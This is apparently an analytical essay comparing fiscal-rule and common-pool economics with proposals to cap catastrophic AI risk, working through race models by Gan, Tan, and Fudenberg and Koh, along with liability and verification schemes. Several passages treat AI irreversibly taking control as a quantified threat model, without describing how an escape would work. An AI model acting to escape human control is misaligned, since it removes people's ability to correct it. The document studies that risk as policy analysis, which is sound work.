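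They also show that, for plausible forms of satisfaction and investment return, the best cap tightens as the bias grows and loosens as investment becomes more productive. They assume perfect enforcement and no shocks, so their result has to be weighed against the need for flexibility. Like Krogstrup and Wyplosz, they worry about creative accounting, so they don't exempt investment from the cap.

Two recent surveys that Bergmann and Moretti cite find no clear effect of fiscal rules in general on public investment, but strict rules seem to reduce it. In one early study, American states that had to fund spending as they went cut capital spending by about 20 percent and other spending by 11 percent. Similarly, if a shared AI risk allowance counted dangerous experiments done for safety in the same way as product releases, a developer running short of allowance might give up the experiments first.

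### Telling bias from a sensible change of plan

Someone could accept this theory and still deny that it describes real governments, which perhaps broke their limits because circumstances changed and the limits were badly drawn. A single breach can't settle this, because in these models outsiders can't see the need that might justify it. In the invented case, even an unbiased government spends 75 in a crisis. Its behaviour differs from a biased government's in ordinary years, so any test has to look at many decisions together.

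Yared's evidence on ageing is stronger than any count of broken rules because everyone foresaw the costs of ageing. The evidence is consistent with either present bias or a common pool, since both lead governments to save too little.

A government that merely responds to surprises should make forecasts that are too pessimistic about as often as they are too optimistic. But Yared cites research showing that euro-area governments used overoptimistic growth forecasts to comply with their deficit rules. Hiding spending also suggests a bias toward overspending, because a government with a good reason to exceed a limit can use the escape clause and defend itself in public. Brazil's president Dilma Rousseff lost office in 2016 after using state-run banks to pay government expenses outside the fiscal law. Many American states pay their employees partly in future pensions, which their budget rules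 don't count.

It also matters when a government loosens a limit and whether it later restores it. Congress capped federal spending in 2011 and raised the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018, when the economy was growing. That looks more like bias than adaptation, and it also fits poorly with Halac and Yared's account, in which limits fail in crises. Still, the caps may have been too tight from the start, and they excluded most of the pension and health spending that drove the rise in debt.

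Switzerland is a more encouraging case. Its government debt rose from 13 percent of GDP in 1990 to 29 percent in 2003, when it adopted its rule, and had fallen to 20 percent by 2016. But voters who were already tired of debt may have produced both the rule and the restraint. To separate the rule's effect from the voters', one would want to compare governments that had a limit imposed on them with similar governments that did not, but countries don't adopt their rules that way.

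## Whether a catastrophic risk allowance is a common pool

A fiscal rule limits a number that finance ministries already publish. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the danger from AI, so a government that wanted to limit that danger would first have to decide what to count, over what period, and whose activity to include.

### What the proposals would limit

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, borrow methods from aviation and nuclear power. They start with a risk tolerance, which they define as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. It combines probability, severity and time, for example a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance by a democratic process, much as the US aviation regulator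 limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Until then, they want developers to set and publish their own.

They describe the tolerance as a budget that developers may "spend" on different capabilities. A developer that wanted better coding models, which could also help with cyberattacks, might assign more of its budget to cyber risk and less to other risks. It would then translate the budget into things it can measure. In their fictional example, a score of 60 percent on a test of hacking skill triggers a required level of security, which should keep the chance of serious economic damage below 1 percent a year. A developer that can't provide that security must pause development.

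*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could require each leading AI company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent per month. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors would have to estimate the risk in advance because people could not recover from such a catastrophe and learn from it.

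The group acknowledges that one percent a month is a very loose limit by the standards of other industries. Spread over the hours in a month, it is about 14,000 times the hourly rate that the aviation rule allows for a single aircraft in flight.

No published proposal seems to set one binding limit on total risk for the industry or the world, so a shared risk allowance is for now an extension of existing ideas. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as a total for society, but then have one developer divide it among its own capabilities. The AI Futures Project starts from an overall level of risk but caps only the individual companies. *CENTRY* (2026) uses "risk budget" more narrowly still, for the sum of the risks that one organisation accepts from its data, hardware and models. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that Anthropic itself calls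 safety "a collective action problem" and want the same minimum safety thresholds for every company, but each company would meet them separately.

### Adding up the danger

The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Hazard rates add up over time to a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a monthly hazard of 0.01 sustained for a year. The hazards sum to 0.12, which corresponds to a chance of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly lower than the sum because each later month adds risk only if the earlier ones passed safely.

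Hazards from different companies add up in the same way. One company at 1 percent a month for 18 months creates a cumulative hazard of 0.18, or a 16 percent chance of catastrophe. Three companies create 0.54, or 42 percent. The last column below shows the cap that would hold the total at 40 percent.

| Companies | Chance of catastrophe in 18 months at 1% a month each | Monthly cap that holds the total at 40% |
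|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.57% |
| 10 | 83% | 0.28% |

Even if every company complies with a 1 percent cap, the total risk rises with each new entrant. A government could lower the cap whenever a company entered, but the existing companies would then lose part of their allowance because another company decided to enter.

The AI Futures Project derived its cap from an example with three companies, covering the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. The group supposes that regulation could reduce that risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China, and says that with three companies the reduced risk comes to roughly 1 percent a month.

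The group doesn't say how many months it divided by. Dividing by 18 gives the right answer, but the rule is meant to slow companies down. If they took 30 months, three companies at 1 percent a month would together create a 59 percent chance of catastrophe, and the cap would have to be 0.57 percent a month to hold the total at 40 percent. A monthly cap therefore doesn't fix the total risk, even if no other company joins.

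A monthly cap can increase total risk, because risk comes from two sources. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates state hazard, which builds up for as long as a model of a given capability exists, from step hazard, which comes from each advance to a stronger model. Suppose a company plans an advance with a step hazard of 0.18 however long it takes, and its existing models have a state hazard of 0.5 percent a month. If the company finishes in 18 months, its risk is 1.5 percent a month, which breaks the cap, and the total chance of catastrophe is 24 percent. If it takes 36 months, its risk is exactly 1 percent a month, which complies, but the total chance is 30 percent.

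That example leaves out the main reason for slowing down, which is to use the extra time for safety research. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and only then repeats the development it would have done at full speed. In a version that also allows for some safety research during development, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan fitted that number to the AI Futures Project's guesses.

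Adding up the companies' risks can also overstate or understate the total. If three companies each add a 1 percent monthly risk by selling a model that could help the same terrorist group build a weapon, and the group needs only one model, the total is closer to 1 percent a month than to 3. The sum can be too low because one company's progress can speed up rivals that steal its models or train their own on its output. The AI Futures Project admits that assessments of a single company's near-term risk would have trouble counting this.

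### Ostrom's tests

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. In these common pools, what one user takes is unavailable to the others, and keeping users out is difficult but not impossible. Whether people overuse a pool depends on who gains, who bears the losses and how quickly the pool refills.

One company's risky experiment does not physically prevent another's, so danger doesn't run out the way fish do. But a shared limit on total risk would create a common pool in Ostrom's sense. If governments allowed a cumulative hazard of 0.51 and two companies together used 0.4, the third would have only 0.11 left. Every company would then have a reason to use the allowance before its rivals did, unless governments had divided it in advance.

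Humanity's chance of survival is a common pool even without any rule, because every dangerous system draws on it. A company that adds a hazard of 0.18 when nobody else is taking risks lowers that chance by 16 percentage points. If two others have each added as much, the company lowers it by only 11 or 12 points, and if nine others have, by about 3. Each further draw does less damage than the one before, so a developer that expects its rivals to be reckless has less reason to hold back. In a fishery, by contrast, fish become harder to catch as the stock shrinks, which restrains the fleet a little.

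Excluding users from either pool is hard but possible. The most capable models require huge numbers of specialised chips, and Gan cites research showing that regulators can detect and monitor these chips. A government can therefore stop a company on its own territory, but it has much less power over a foreign one and can't recall a model that anyone could download. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It therefore suggests setting the American limit at the level of risk the country could achieve acting alone, and loosening it if China speeds up.

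Ostrom found that shared resources lasted longer when they had clear boundaries, monitors accountable to the users, and penalties that began small and grew. AI risk has no agreed boundary yet, but it helps that there are only a few leading companies. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies that trusted the same assessors could agree on a level of risk themselves and lower it in stages. It calls this very fragile, because one defection could send everyone back to racing.

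The gains fit the common-pool account less well. A district keeps nearly all the benefit of its harbour, but an AI developer's customers also gain from its products, and other companies learn from its methods. A developer that ignored these wider benefits might take too little risk. However, part of its own gain comes from beating its rivals, and that part is worth nothing to the public.

The cost also differs from a tax bill. If five districts share a bill and five more join, each district's share halves, but a person killed in a catastrophe loses no less because everyone else dies too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of the AI race on this fact. A developer's owners have every reason to count their own deaths in full but may leave out everyone else's. If they do, each of *n* equally placed developers counts 1/*n* of the loss to the group,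 as in the law of 1/*n*, and a far smaller fraction of the loss to humanity.

Even that assumes the owners fear death as much as other people do. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that their careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk. They note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned a chance of doom of about 10 to 25 percent in interviews and have kept developing AI.

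Smaller catastrophes do produce something like a tax bill. A company can't pay more than it owns, so its victims bear any losses beyond that. A proposal on Lawfare, a website about law and security, would make the other leading AI companies pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. This would give each company a reason to look less risky, but it wouldn't limit the total danger.

The rule determines when the pool refills. A monthly cap refills every month, while a ten-year allowance refills only when the decade ends. The danger follows neither schedule. Once a risky experiment has ended safely, it adds no further risk, and the only remaining threat comes from systems that are still in use or held by someone else.

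A long-term allowance would be hard to keep. Suppose a government allows a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years and the developers use all of it in two. No damage has occurred and the government expects large benefits from continuing, so it grants another 10 percent. If this happens every two years, the chance of catastrophe over the decade is 41 percent. Two quiet years would be weak evidence that the systems were safer than the government thought, though it might cite them as a reason for the new grant. Even if the 10 percent estimate were exactly right, there would be a 90 percent chance of two quiet years.

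Safety research can make future models less risky, so that the remaining allowance covers more development, but it can't restore the allowance developers have already used. Without further safety research, the last and most capable model in Gan's scenario would create about 57 times the permitted hazard. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17 months to close that gap.

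### How danger differs from debt

Even when a government hides spending, as Brazil's did with its state banks, auditors can eventually find the loans and add them up, but assessors can only estimate the danger from AI. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave too little evidence. Growiec and Prettner collect expert estimates of the chance of doom that range from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent.

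Estimates are uncertain even for harms that happen every day. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber threshold on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

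An uncertain estimate is easy to shift toward the result someone wants. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. With equal weights the average is 2.55 percent, and the company breaks a 1 percent cap. If the government gives the first assessor 85 percent of the weight, the average falls to about 0.8 percent and the company complies, although nothing about its systems has changed. The AI Futures Project would use the same weights for every company, which prevents some favouritism, but it still expects companies to press the assessors for lower numbers. It also notes that an existing outside report on the companies' risks, by the evaluation group METR, contains no numerical estimates.

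The interest rate on public debt can also rise as the debt grows, because lenders charge more when they doubt a government will repay. The extra interest appears in the next budget. This warning often comes late, but a finance minister can't ignore it for long. AI developers face no similar charge that rises with the total risk. Courts and insurers might impose part of such a charge for accidents that leave survivors to sue, but they couldn't for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect damages.

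Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the risk of human extinction makes people more impatient. Having children can partly or fully offset the risk of one's own death, since something one cares about continues, but it can't offset the risk of everyone dying. People value the future less when they think it may not happen, so a higher risk of extinction may give them less reason to invest in preventing it.

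Suppose people discount the future by 2 percent a year and face a constant yearly chance *m* of extinction. The whole future is then worth 1/(0.02 + *m*) years of life today, which is 33 years if *m* is 1 percent and 8 years if *m* is 10 percent. A safety programme that cut *m* by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth 1.15 years in the safer world but only 0.07 in the more dangerous one. Removing the danger entirely would be worth about 17 years in the safer world and 42 in the more dangerous one. The paradox therefore applies to small improvements in a very dangerous world, but may not apply to a remedy that removes most of the danger.

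A government facing a constant extinction risk would still keep to its plans, so this impatience isn't present bias. The government would be just as impatient if there were only one developer in the world, so a common rule wouldn't remove the impatience.

The last difference is that countries can recover from a debt crisis. Governments have defaulted many times. Lenders lose money and the country goes through a bad few years, but the crisis sometimes leads to reforms that politicians had been avoiding, as in the models of Velasco and of Halac and Yared. Nobody would survive an extinction to learn restraint from it. Developers might learn restraint from a smaller AI disaster, but they can't count on one happening first.

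A developer also cannot offset risk the way a government repays debt with a surplus, because no activity has a negative chance of catastrophe. The closest equivalent is publishing a safety method that makes rivals' systems less dangerous. Rivals would get most of the benefit, so each developer has too little incentive to do this, for the same reason it has too little incentive to be careful.

### Overusing a limit that nobody has set

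Someone might object that the comparison fails because a government can exceed a legal debt ceiling, but developers cannot exceed a total for AI risk if nobody has agreed on one.

The objection is right about the legal sense of the word, because no developer can have broken a rule that doesn't exist. But a fishing fleet can exhaust a fishery that has no quota, and deficit bias doesn't depend on a legal limit either. Most of the countries in Yared's data had no fiscal rule when their debt began to rise.

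A small example shows how developers could take too much risk when they have no agreed limit. Each of three developers can take a shortcut that gains it 2 and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each of them would lose 100. Each shortcut therefore adds an expected loss of 1 for every developer. Every developer takes the shortcut, because its own gain of 2 is more than its own added loss of 1. Each then gains 2 but has an expected loss of 3, so all three would have been better off if nobody had taken it. Harm to anyone outside the three companies is not included in these figures.

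It is much harder to say how much developers overuse the pool. Growiec and Prettner ask how much existential risk a planner who cared about everyone would accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how much people value becoming extremely rich. If the value of consumption levels off, as most of the evidence they cite suggests, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to build the most powerful systems at all. If the value keeps rising without limit, the growth can be worth the risk, but the planner would still pay a lot for safety. Barro's benchmark for debt also rests on assumptions, such as an interest rate above the growth rate, but changing them doesn't move the answer from borrowing freely to not borrowing at all.

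For the same reason, nobody can yet say that a particular company has taken more than its share. That would require a total and a way of dividing it, and every way of dividing it has drawbacks. Equal shares for every company, which is the effect of a cap of 1 percent each, would let a company double its allowance by splitting in two. They would also penalise two companies that merged and stopped racing each other. Shares based on computing power would favour the companies that are already largest. Shares based on past risk would reward whoever had been most reckless before the rule began, giving developers the same reason to rush that the Danish councils had.

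## What models of the AI race predict about shared danger

Developers have reason to rush even when no rule is approaching, because arriving first has its own rewards. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of arriving first weakens its reasons to be careful. Each developer decides only once, so it can't slow down when it sees a rival slow down. Later models let the race unfold over time. In some of them, a bigger potential disaster does nothing to slow the race, while in others it makes restraint possible.

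### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why competing developers hurry. The hazard externality is the part of the danger a developer creates that falls on others, which the developer therefore does not count. The contest motive is the gain from arriving before rivals, which would exist even if the danger were not shared.

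In the model, *N* developers cross the dangerous period from the AI Futures Project's example, each putting a constant share of its computing power into making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If none happens, each developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B*. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. With three developers, each wins a third of the time if they arrive together, but one that arrives a year before the other two wins 55 percent of the time.

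Going slower gives safety research more time. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Whether a developer accepts the extra month depends on how large *V* is and how much of it the developer takes into account.

If a common rule delays three developers by a month, all their income arrives a month later, which lowers its value by 0.25 percent at the 3 percent annual interest rate *r* that Gan assumes. The delay changes nobody's chance of winning the prize, since it holds all three back equally. They should therefore accept it if *V* is at least 0.25 percent.

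Now suppose each developer chooses alone and a lottery awards the prize. A developer that waits a month still gives up 0.25 percent, but it reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard, so its business becomes safer by *V*/3. It ignores the equal benefit to each rival, so it waits only if *V* is at least 0.75 percent, three times what it gives up. As in the districts' harbour problem, each of *N* developers counts only 1/*N* of the harm it does.

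If speed affects who wins, waiting a month also costs a developer 2.5 percent of the value of its business through worse odds. It gives up 2.75 percent in total and still counts only a third of the benefit, so *V* must reach about 8.3 percent. In general, the lowest acceptable *V* is *r* under a common rule and *Nr* without a contest. For racing developers it is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)q$$

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds (0.075 here) and *q* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn (one half).

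| Who chooses the pace | Lowest *V* for a month's delay | Computing power used for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Each developer, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer, contest, counting all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each developer, contest, counting a third of the hazard | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

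The common rule nearly halts development, which still finishes in 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold in that time. With constant computing power, Gan's formulas imply that development would take roughly 75 years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe it could achieve would be 47 percent.

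Gan describes the result as an illustration, and the 18 months, the 75 percent, the 40 percent that regulation might achieve and the three companies are all judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan, an economist and the working paper's sole author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output. Waiting helps only if safety research progresses in the meantime. Without that progress, a slower developer would just spend longer exposed to the dangerous systems it already had, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

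### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that the contest explains depends on which motive is removed first. Removing the contest first would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap to the common rule's 6 percent. If developers first counted all the hazard they add, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards would close only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

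The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. The contest multiplies a developer's gain from saving a month by eleven, from 0.25 to 2.75 percent. Counting only a third of the hazard then triples the *V* it requires. The race therefore can't be attributed to one motive alone. Gan also reports the average over the two orders, 65 percent.

The model assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level makes that choice worthwhile, rather than measuring it. The model would therefore count anything else that makes real developers hurry, such as a founder's ambition, as part of the contest. If the dangerous period lasted less than about 13 months, no contest would be strong enough to make putting half into research an equilibrium.

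The split also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a month of delay is worth only 1.7 percent to racing developers, so a weaker contest is enough to explain their haste. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if it is removed before the hazard externality and 20 percent if it is removed after. The average is 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the assumed speed. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, but the model concerns a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous than the average future the researchers had in mind.

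If the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays constant, adding developers makes each of them hurry more. With two developers, each uses 11 percent of its computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each uses as much as it can, and the chance is 81 percent. If each newcomer instead brings its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, from one developer to five. Each company's speed would then be a misleading measure of total risk.

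One developer's restraint achieves little. If only one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of it comes from the careful developer creating less hazard itself, since the chance would have fallen to 61 percent even if the rivals had not slowed.

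The improvement leaves the careful developer worse off. By Gan's formulas, that developer arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. The expected value of its business falls by about a fifth, even though it is much more likely to survive, while each rival's expected value more than doubles. Under a common rule, each of the three developers' expected value would more than triple.

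### When the size of the disaster drops out

Developers in Gan's model take into account a third of the danger they add, while in Tan's model the danger has no effect on the decision to deploy first.

Two players are close to deploying a very powerful AI. The system is safe with probability *p*, and if it is safe it is worth *W*, of which the player who deploys second gets a share *s*. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. Deploying first costs *I*. The expected results for the leader and the follower are

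$$L=(1-s)\,pW-(1-p)D-I,\qquad F=s\,pW-(1-p)D$$

*D* cancels out of the difference between the two payoffs because both players suffer the disaster no matter who caused it. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*s*)*pW* is greater than *I*.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, the follower gets none of the prize and a disaster would cost each player 100. Leading is then better than following if the prize is worth more than 20. At a prize of 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so both want to lead. A player who asked only whether deployment was worthwhile would wait until the prize reached 120, and a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until 220. If the disaster were ten times worse, those two thresholds would rise to 1,020 and 2,020, but the players would still race once the prize exceeded 20. Tan calls the range of prizes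 in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

The algebra is right, but it assumes that somebody will deploy. The follower expects to lose 50 only because the leader has already deployed. If neither deployed, both would be at zero, which is better than the leader's loss of 30. In Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, a player who holds back can expect the other to hold back too. The same numbers then give a threshold of 120 instead of 20, and the threshold rises with the size of the disaster.

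Tan defends the assumption by starting the model late, when the race is under way and a player can't influence whether a rival accelerates. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, starts earlier, when players can still choose whether to race. It finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible because they apply to different stages of the race, so the disagreement is about which stage the race has reached.

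Tan also assumes that the players are risk-neutral, that they are equally good at safety and that coming second is close to worthless. The race gets worse if each player instead thinks its own system is safer. If each gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, leading saves it an expected 10 in disaster losses. This offsets the whole cost of deployment, so each would deploy for a prize worth almost nothing. A bigger disaster then speeds up the race, because each player is more anxious to keep the technology out of the other's hands. A party that expects its successor to waste public money has a similar reason to spend it first.

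Tan concludes that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, since it would only persuade players that *D* is large. This seems too strong, because an accident might also persuade them that their systems are less likely to be safe. If *p* fell from a half to a quarter in the example, the racing threshold would double to 40, because a prize is worth less to someone who doubts the system will work. That is still far below the 340 at which the expected benefits of deployment would cover its expected harms.

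### Why rivals might slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. If they meant it, they face something closer to a coordination problem than to the race Tan describes.

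Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show when profit-seeking firms could solve that problem without a government. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed fraction of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. When it exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, which is the only harm they care about.

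In an invented example, a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20 percent a year and cuts its rival's by 16 percent. The interest rate is 5 percent, the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same at any level above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow 4 percent a year. If both keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow 2 percent a year and there is no danger.

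When the hazard is below 2 percent a year, the firms gain more from the extra growth of racing than they lose from the danger, and they can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Between 2 and 10 percent, both would be better off pacing, but they may still end up racing. At 5 percent, each firm is worth 33 times its current yearly profit if both pace and 17 times if both race. Each firm will race if it expects its rival to keep racing, and slow down if it expects its rival to stop alongside it once they draw level.

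When the hazard is above 10 percent, a firm in the lead prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Slowing reduces its profit growth by 10 percentage points but removes all the danger until the rival catches up. Racing at all times is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

Better safety research reduces the danger directly. It also makes firms more willing to keep to the threshold, because they give up less growth by doing so when the threshold rises faster. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed, the two boundaries would fall from 2 and 10 percent to 1 and 5 percent. Patience also helps, at least when the hazard grows as firms move further past the threshold.

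Pacing may no longer be possible if the firms' systems have already advanced too far ahead of safety research. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so with a 5 percent hazard, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety research could catch up within about twelve and a half years. If it would take longer, they would prefer to race and collect the profits while they lasted.

### Hidden progress and distrust

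Pacing works in the middle range because a firm that speeds up will set off a race. The threat of a race is a weaker deterrent if the rival finds out late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which only its developer knows about it. A firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

With a 5 percent hazard, pacing in the invented example holds as long as the lag is shorter than about eleven years, but the contest in that example is mild. In a fiercer contest, full speed might raise a firm's own profits at 100 percent a year and cut its rival's at 96 percent. Racing together would still bring 4 percent growth, and the hazard would be the same, but pacing would break down if the lag exceeded eighteen months. If the hazard is high enough, a firm will keep to the threshold no matter how long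 the lag is.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop developing a technology but can never restart. Only development is dangerous, so once both have stopped they can safely keep earning from what they have built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops past the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped there. A firm at that point knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too.

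In one numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 times a period's current profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.2 times, and stopping while the rival races on forever is worth only 0.7 times. If a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. If it notices sooner, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, as in the war of attrition over taxes. The faster they notice, the less they gain by holding out, and the less they overshoot the point where stopping together is better for both.

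Each firm may also suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop. Suppose that noticing takes two periods on average. If each firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9 percent chance of being sensible, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. Above 17 percent, the chance that two sensible firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows. Firms in this example need only a little trust because stopping together is worth much more to them than racing.

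Faster detection can also make things worse. Two sensible firms might plan to stop on the same day without waiting for proof, but if proof arrives quickly, each is tempted to keep going until it has seen the other stop. In the same example, with about an 8 percent chance that the rival is sensible, the firms can agree to stop together when it takes more than about 2.3 periods to notice that a rival has stopped. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, that agreement breaks down and no other plan for stopping replaces it. Below 0.6, one firm can safely stop first, because the other will follow almost immediately.

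### What the basic fiscal model leaves out

None of these papers compares AI with public debt. Gan's requirement of *Nr* has the same origin as the law of 1/*n*, but they differ in two important ways.

In the basic common-pool model, districts don't compete with each other. A district gains nothing from its neighbour's harbour being smaller than its own, apart from a lower tax bill. Economists include rivalry in other explanations of debt, such as the war of attrition and strategic debt, but it doesn't drive the overspending in the simplest case. The usual fiscal remedy, making somebody consider the whole cost, would do less for AI because developers also compete for a prize. If a finance minister made every district count its full cost, the districts would build efficient harbours. Developers who counted all the hazard they add would still race, and in Gan's main calibration the chance of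 catastrophe would be 33 percent rather than 6.

The fiscal model also has no close equivalent to the restraint that fear of a common disaster can produce. In the two-year example of a shared treasury, each group takes as much as all the groups together leave behind, however small the treasury gets. Velasco's groups can agree to stop overspending when debt is high, but they need a threat to enforce the agreement. A leading firm facing a high enough hazard would slow down without an agreement or a threat.

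This difference depends on how danger accumulates. Fudenberg and Koh assume in both papers that it comes only from the most advanced firm, so that firm can remove all of it by slowing down, for as long as it leads. In Gan's model, the developers' hazards add up, so each controls only its own part. If the real danger is that a single very capable system escapes control, the leader may have a strong reason to be careful. If every company's systems are about equally dangerous, the leader can do much less to make anyone safe, including itself, and the comparison with a shared tax bill is closer. Both papers also assume that the firms know how large the hazard is and, in the pacing model, where the safety threshold lies, but real firms don't know either.

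### Liability, shared prizes and limits on speed

In Tan's model, the disaster deters neither player because both bear the loss and it cancels out, so Tan considers a penalty that only the leader pays. A developer would deposit money before deploying, for example through a catastrophe bond, and lose it if it deployed a system that no independent body had certified. In the numerical example, a penalty of 20 for an unsafe system would raise the racing threshold from 20 to 40. Raising it to the planner's threshold of 220 would take a penalty of 200, twice one player's loss from the disaster. Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so liability is better suited to disasters that people survive. In Tan's formula, the developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but under the proposal it would lose the deposit for any uncertified launch,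 which should deter more.

The Lawfare proposal, shared residual liability, would make a company's rivals pay the damages it can't cover, each in proportion to its own risk. Suppose three companies each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing an accident that costs $50 billion, and each can pay $20 billion. If one doubles its risk, the expected damage rises by $500 million a year. Its own expected bill rises by $200 million under ordinary liability and by $300 million under the shared scheme, because it also takes on a larger share of the unpaid damages from its rivals' accidents. Each rival's expected bill rises by $100 million, which gives the companies a reason to watch one another.

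The same scheme could speed up a race to deploy. In the two-player example, the leader that had to pay 20 for a disaster waited until the prize was worth 40. If its rival had to cover a further 30, following would cost more than leading, and the leader would deploy once the prize was worth 10. The scheme avoids this only if a company that has not deployed counts as low-risk and owes very little. It would also require measuring each company's risk, which nobody can yet do reliably.

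Sharing the prize weakens the contest directly. Tan calculates that a follower would need about 45 percent of the prize in the numerical example for the racing threshold to match the planner's, and closer to half if the disaster were worse. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's total value, with the contest otherwise unchanged, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. But a promise to share is time-inconsistent. Every developer might sincerely agree beforehand to share its winnings, but the winner would no longer want to, and a winner as dominant as Tan imagines could refuse.

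Transparency has mixed effects. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could reveal progress before deployment and so make pacing easier to sustain. Tan agrees that verification would reduce risk-taking early in a race, since a leader that knows its rival is far behind can be more careful. Near the end, verification might increase risk-taking, because a player that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine verification with a shared prize.

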